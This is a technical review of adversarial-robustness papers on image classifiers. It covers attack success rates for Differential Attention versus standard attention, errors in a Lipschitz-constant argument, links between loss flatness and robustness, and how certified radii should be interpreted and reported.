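|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.7% | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 67.7% | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 85.0% | 1.80 |
| 0.85 | 75.3% | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 49.6% | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 41.6% | 1.95 |

Up to a weight of 0.8, attacks succeed more often as the predicted gradient in the last column gets longer. Beyond that, attack success falls by half while the predicted gradient keeps growing. The paper attributes the fall to excessive subtraction. The angle, gradient lengths or margins may also have changed during training, which would affect the result, but the table does not include them. Masked gradients could also lower attack success, and running AutoAttack at each weight would help rule that out.

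At an attack budget of 1/255 on CIFAR images, networks with one or two layers are more vulnerable with Differential Attention than with standard attention. Attacks on Differential Attention networks succeed less often as layers are added, and the deeper ones resist attacks better than standard networks of the same depth. At 4/255 this advantage disappears because attacks succeed on nearly every image against both kinds of network.

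The paper attributes the reversal to noise cancellation that builds up over the layers. It bounds the effect of a perturbation after D layers by (αL)^D for Differential Attention and M^D for standard attention, where L and M are the average Lipschitz constants of a layer and α, which is below 1, represents the cancellation. The paper then infers a depth at which the two bounds cross, but they cannot cross if the averages are fixed, because two positive numbers raised to the same power are equal only if the numbers are equal. For example, if αL is 0.9 and M is 1, Differential Attention has the smaller bound at every depth. A crossing would require the averages to change with depth, and the paper gives no account of how they would.

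Multiplying L by the factor α counts the cancellation twice, because L is already the constant of the layer after the subtraction. The factor is also an average reduction, so it cannot tighten a worst-case bound.

### Testing the disclaimer

Takahashi and colleagues state that their linear approximation is valid for small perturbations but "may not fully capture global nonlinear effects in deep networks". They also state that they treat the attention layer separately from the rest of the network and leave out natural disturbances such as camera noise. These limits are sensible, but the researchers do not say how small a perturbation has to be for the approximation to hold. Their measurements of gradient alignment and Lipschitz constants use noise of up to 8/255.

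The ranking of their models changes well within that range. These are the attack success rates for networks with four attention layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| ℓ∞ budget | Differential Attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| 1/255 | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| 2/255 | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| 4/255 | 63.2% | 64.9% |

Differential Attention is clearly worse at the two smallest budgets, level at 2/255 and slightly better at 4/255. The difference at 4/255 is less than two points, so another pair of trained networks might not show it. The paper describes this as the same pattern seen on CIFAR. The convergence at 4/255 is similar, but at 1/255 the deeper CIFAR networks with Differential Attention had an advantage.

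A change of ranking does not prove that the linear approximation fails, because it can also happen between two exactly linear models. Suppose each model correctly classifies two images, which are at distances 1 and 10 from the decision boundary in the first model and 3 and 4 in the second. At a budget of 2, the first model is worse because an attack can make it misclassify one image, while the second still classifies both correctly. At a budget of 5, the second is worse because an attack can make it misclassify both images, while the first still misclassifies only one. The change of ranking does show that a ratio of gradient lengths cannot rank the models, because the ratio includes neither the budget nor the margins.

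The argument about Lipschitz constants has a more basic fault. For an attention map A, the authors define the local constant at x as

L(x) = the largest value of ‖A(x + ξ) − A(x)‖ / ‖ξ‖ over all changes ξ other than zero

This definition covers changes of every size. The proof then uses the inequality L(x) ≤ the norm of the gradient at x, but the inequality should be reversed. For tiny changes in the steepest direction, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the gradient norm, so L(x) is at least that large and can be much larger. For the margin of the example network at x = 0, the gradient is 0.5, but an input change of 0.3 moves the margin from 1 to −0.85, a ratio of 6.2.

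Even if the inequality were correct, it would not show which kind of attention has the smaller constant. If one constant is at most 1.8 and the other is at most 1, the first could still be 0.5 and the second 0.9. The authors wrongly treat the ratio of the upper bounds as a bound on the ratio of the constants. They also use this ratio to compare certified radii, so that comparison is also unproven.

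The experiments estimate L(x) from random noise, so they do not fix this problem. Like CLEVER's sample, the noise can miss the steepest changes, and without extrapolation the estimate can be too low but never too high. For a linear score with 3,072 equal weights, even the best of 1,000 random changes gives an estimate about 16 times too small in the ℓ2 norm. The error is probably smaller for an attention map, which has many entries, but it may differ between the two kinds of attention.

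The estimates also do not predict the attack results across depths. The average estimate per layer rises as the networks get deeper, while attack success at 1/255 falls.

The disclaimer that the theory applies only to small perturbations doesn't cover any of this, because the inequality is wrong for small perturbations too.

### What the attacks establish

The attack results do not depend on the theory. Each successful attack finds an altered image that changes the network's decision. In the one-layer network with λ = 0.8, at least 85 per cent of the attacked images had such an alteration within 1/255. Takahashi and colleagues found that attacks on their one-layer networks succeeded more often with Differential Attention than with standard attention. PGD with three random starts raised the success rates without changing their order.

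These rates are lower bounds on the share of vulnerable images, so they cannot rank the networks alone. The ranking also requires the attacks to come about equally close to the worst case in both networks. The authors also used AutoAttack, which makes this more plausible. A well-supported version of their claim is that, in small networks trained on CIFAR images with one attention layer, the attacks tried at small ℓ∞ budgets succeeded more often against Differential Attention than against standard attention.

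Their appendix shows how much depends on stating the budget. Adversarial training at 0.25/255 lowered attack success at the same budget from 33.1 to 25.4 per cent, but at 1/255 attack success rose from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent. The sentence "adversarial training made the network more robust" is true at the first budget and false at the second. (Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 87.0 to 95.2 per cent. Adversarial training usually lowers it, so the two training runs may have differed in other ways.)

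### Scope statements in other papers

Two more papers address scope directly. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) studies whether networks are more robust if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users are likely to misread robustness certificates. The table lists their wording alongside phrases from Takahashi and colleagues and from three papers on verification and attribution patching.

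| Source | Wording | What a reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues | "flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness" | "robustness" here limits the loss, not the decision |
| Zhang and Wang | "not as a deployment-computable global constant" | nothing |
| Maleki and colleagues | the set of false proofs "is empty" | in exact arithmetic |
| Athavale and colleagues | "Global guarantees are a prerequisite for the true certification" | their own guarantee covers only confident predictions |
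| Takahashi and colleagues | "uniformly more vulnerable than ViT" | only for shallow networks at small budgets |
| Cullen and colleagues | "any ℓp certification can be negated" | only outside a smaller radius in the other norm |

Zhang and Wang are the most careful. Their error bound for attribution patching assumes that the curvature changes at a limited rate, and they say they need this only on the line between the original activation and its replacement. They are less careful when they call another result a guarantee. That result bounds the error in the sum of the separate effects when researchers correct only the estimates with high reliability scores. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the bound includes an unknown smoothness constant for every component, so it does not give a usable number.

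Maleki and colleagues argue that a relaxation never certifies a vulnerable image, because it gives an upper bound on the worst case. The reasoning is valid in theory, but none of the verifiers tested in *No Soundness in the Real World* was sound in practice. Maleki and colleagues also define the property ambiguously, because they define the label y as the class that the network predicts, then refer to it as the true class. An image that the network misclassifies throughout the ball counts towards robust accuracy only under the first definition.

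Athavale and colleagues describe global robustness as strictly stronger than local robustness. This is true of the plain definition, but not once a confidence threshold is added, because the guarantee can then exclude inputs far from the decision boundary that a ball verifier could easily prove robust. The claim that certification requires a global guarantee is also too strong, since a Lipschitz or smoothed classifier can provide a guarantee for each new input as it arrives.

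### Local robustness of the loss

Flatness is a property of the weights, so Walter and colleagues have to connect it to changes in the input. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a list of features φ by a weight matrix w. A small change in the features has the same effect on the product as a suitable change in w. So if the loss barely changes when w changes, it also barely changes when the features change slightly. A Lipschitz constant L for the layers that compute the features limits how much they can change when the input changes, which extends the argument to small changes in the input.

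Their measure of sharpness is

κ = ‖w‖² × (the sum of p_j(1 − p_j) over all classes j) × ‖φ‖²

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. A small κ means a flat loss. For k classes, m features and a feature list of length at least r, a change of the input by δ raises the loss by at most

δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

The second term remains even if κ is zero, so perfect flatness guarantees robustness only within a limited radius. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and L = 10, the bound allows the loss to rise by 0.69 at a distance of about 0.0015. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the result as a tight practical guarantee.

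The bound also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which removes the first-order term. But at a minimum of the average loss, the gradient for an individual training image can still be nonzero. The researchers also argue that all curvature in the network comes from the output, so measuring the last layer is enough. A footnote excludes transformers from this argument because attention adds curvature too.

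Their formula contains the factor p_j(1 − p_j), which approaches zero when the network is very confident. Walter and colleagues use this to change the flatness of a trained network without retraining it. They multiply the last layer's weights by a factor of up to 50, which makes the predictions more confident and the loss flatter. Under a weak attack, the loss then hardly rises at first, but later increases abruptly.

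Scaling all the scores changes no decision, so the smallest harmful change r₀ stays the same. The network has become more robust only by the definition based on the loss. To derive a guarantee about decisions from one about the loss, we need to know the starting loss. If the loss for the correct class stays below ln 2 (about 0.69), that class has a probability above one half, so the network must choose it.

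Flatness also doesn't show that the network is right. When Walter and colleagues followed a ten-step attack at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high, so the attacked image ended up in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong.

### A certificate for the wrong class

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is less exact because the current prediction may already be wrong.

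If an attacker moves the example network's input from 0 to 0.4 and the true class is still A, the margin becomes −1.8 and the network wrongly predicts B. The decision boundary is 0.1895 away, so a verifier can correctly prove that no further change of up to 0.18 will alter this wrong prediction.

A useless classifier can still be certified as robust at every input. Cullen and colleagues imagine one that gives the same class 75 per cent of the vote whatever the input. With two classes, randomized smoothing would certify every input at a radius of 0.67σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

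Experimenters avoid this problem by using labelled test images and counting only correct predictions. In deployment nobody knows the label, so a certificate for a new image cannot show whether someone has already altered it. Cullen and colleagues note that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary, but they treat this as an unproven rule of thumb.

They also warn that a certificate can help an attacker, who learns not to search within the certified radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a reasonable precaution, although a certificate does not reduce the size of the smallest harmful change.

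Their claim about norms is too strong. They prove that an ℓp certificate of radius r offers no protection against ℓq changes beyond

min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) × r

for inputs of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this gives the familiar ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, and an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. Within those limits the certificate still holds, so an attacker who changes norms has not negated it. Beyond them, a harmful change may or may not exist.

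### Guidance on evaluation

In an early guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and colleagues asked researchers to state precisely what an attacker may do and to test each defence with attacks adapted to it. Public benchmarks have since standardised some of these conditions. RobustBench fixes the dataset, norm, budget and attack for each entry, and the verification competition also fixes the hardware and time limits. Readers who look up these rules can tell what a result covers, even if the researchers who report it describe it loosely.

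Cullen and colleagues want certificates presented as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions", which is more than these benchmarks provide. The data distribution matters because a certified accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 may not hold for other photographs, although each proof remains valid for the perturbation ball around its own input.

They also want authors to explain what a radius means for the dataset. A ball of radius 2 around an image could contain every other image in one dataset and none in another. The distance between neighbouring images, such as the two closest MNIST test images, provides some of this context.

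Finally, they ask for comparisons of memory, running time and how well the work runs in parallel. Smoothing needs little memory but many passes through the network, which can run in parallel. Bound propagation may need only one pass, but that pass can use a lot of memory. The verification competition makes such comparisons among verifiers that analyse the network itself, but does not include smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

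Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that even a limited certificate improves security, but they think the word "guarantee" will probably lead users to neglect other protections. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data in statistics, where researchers have studied how explanations affect users' expectations. They propose similar research on how people understand robustness certificates.
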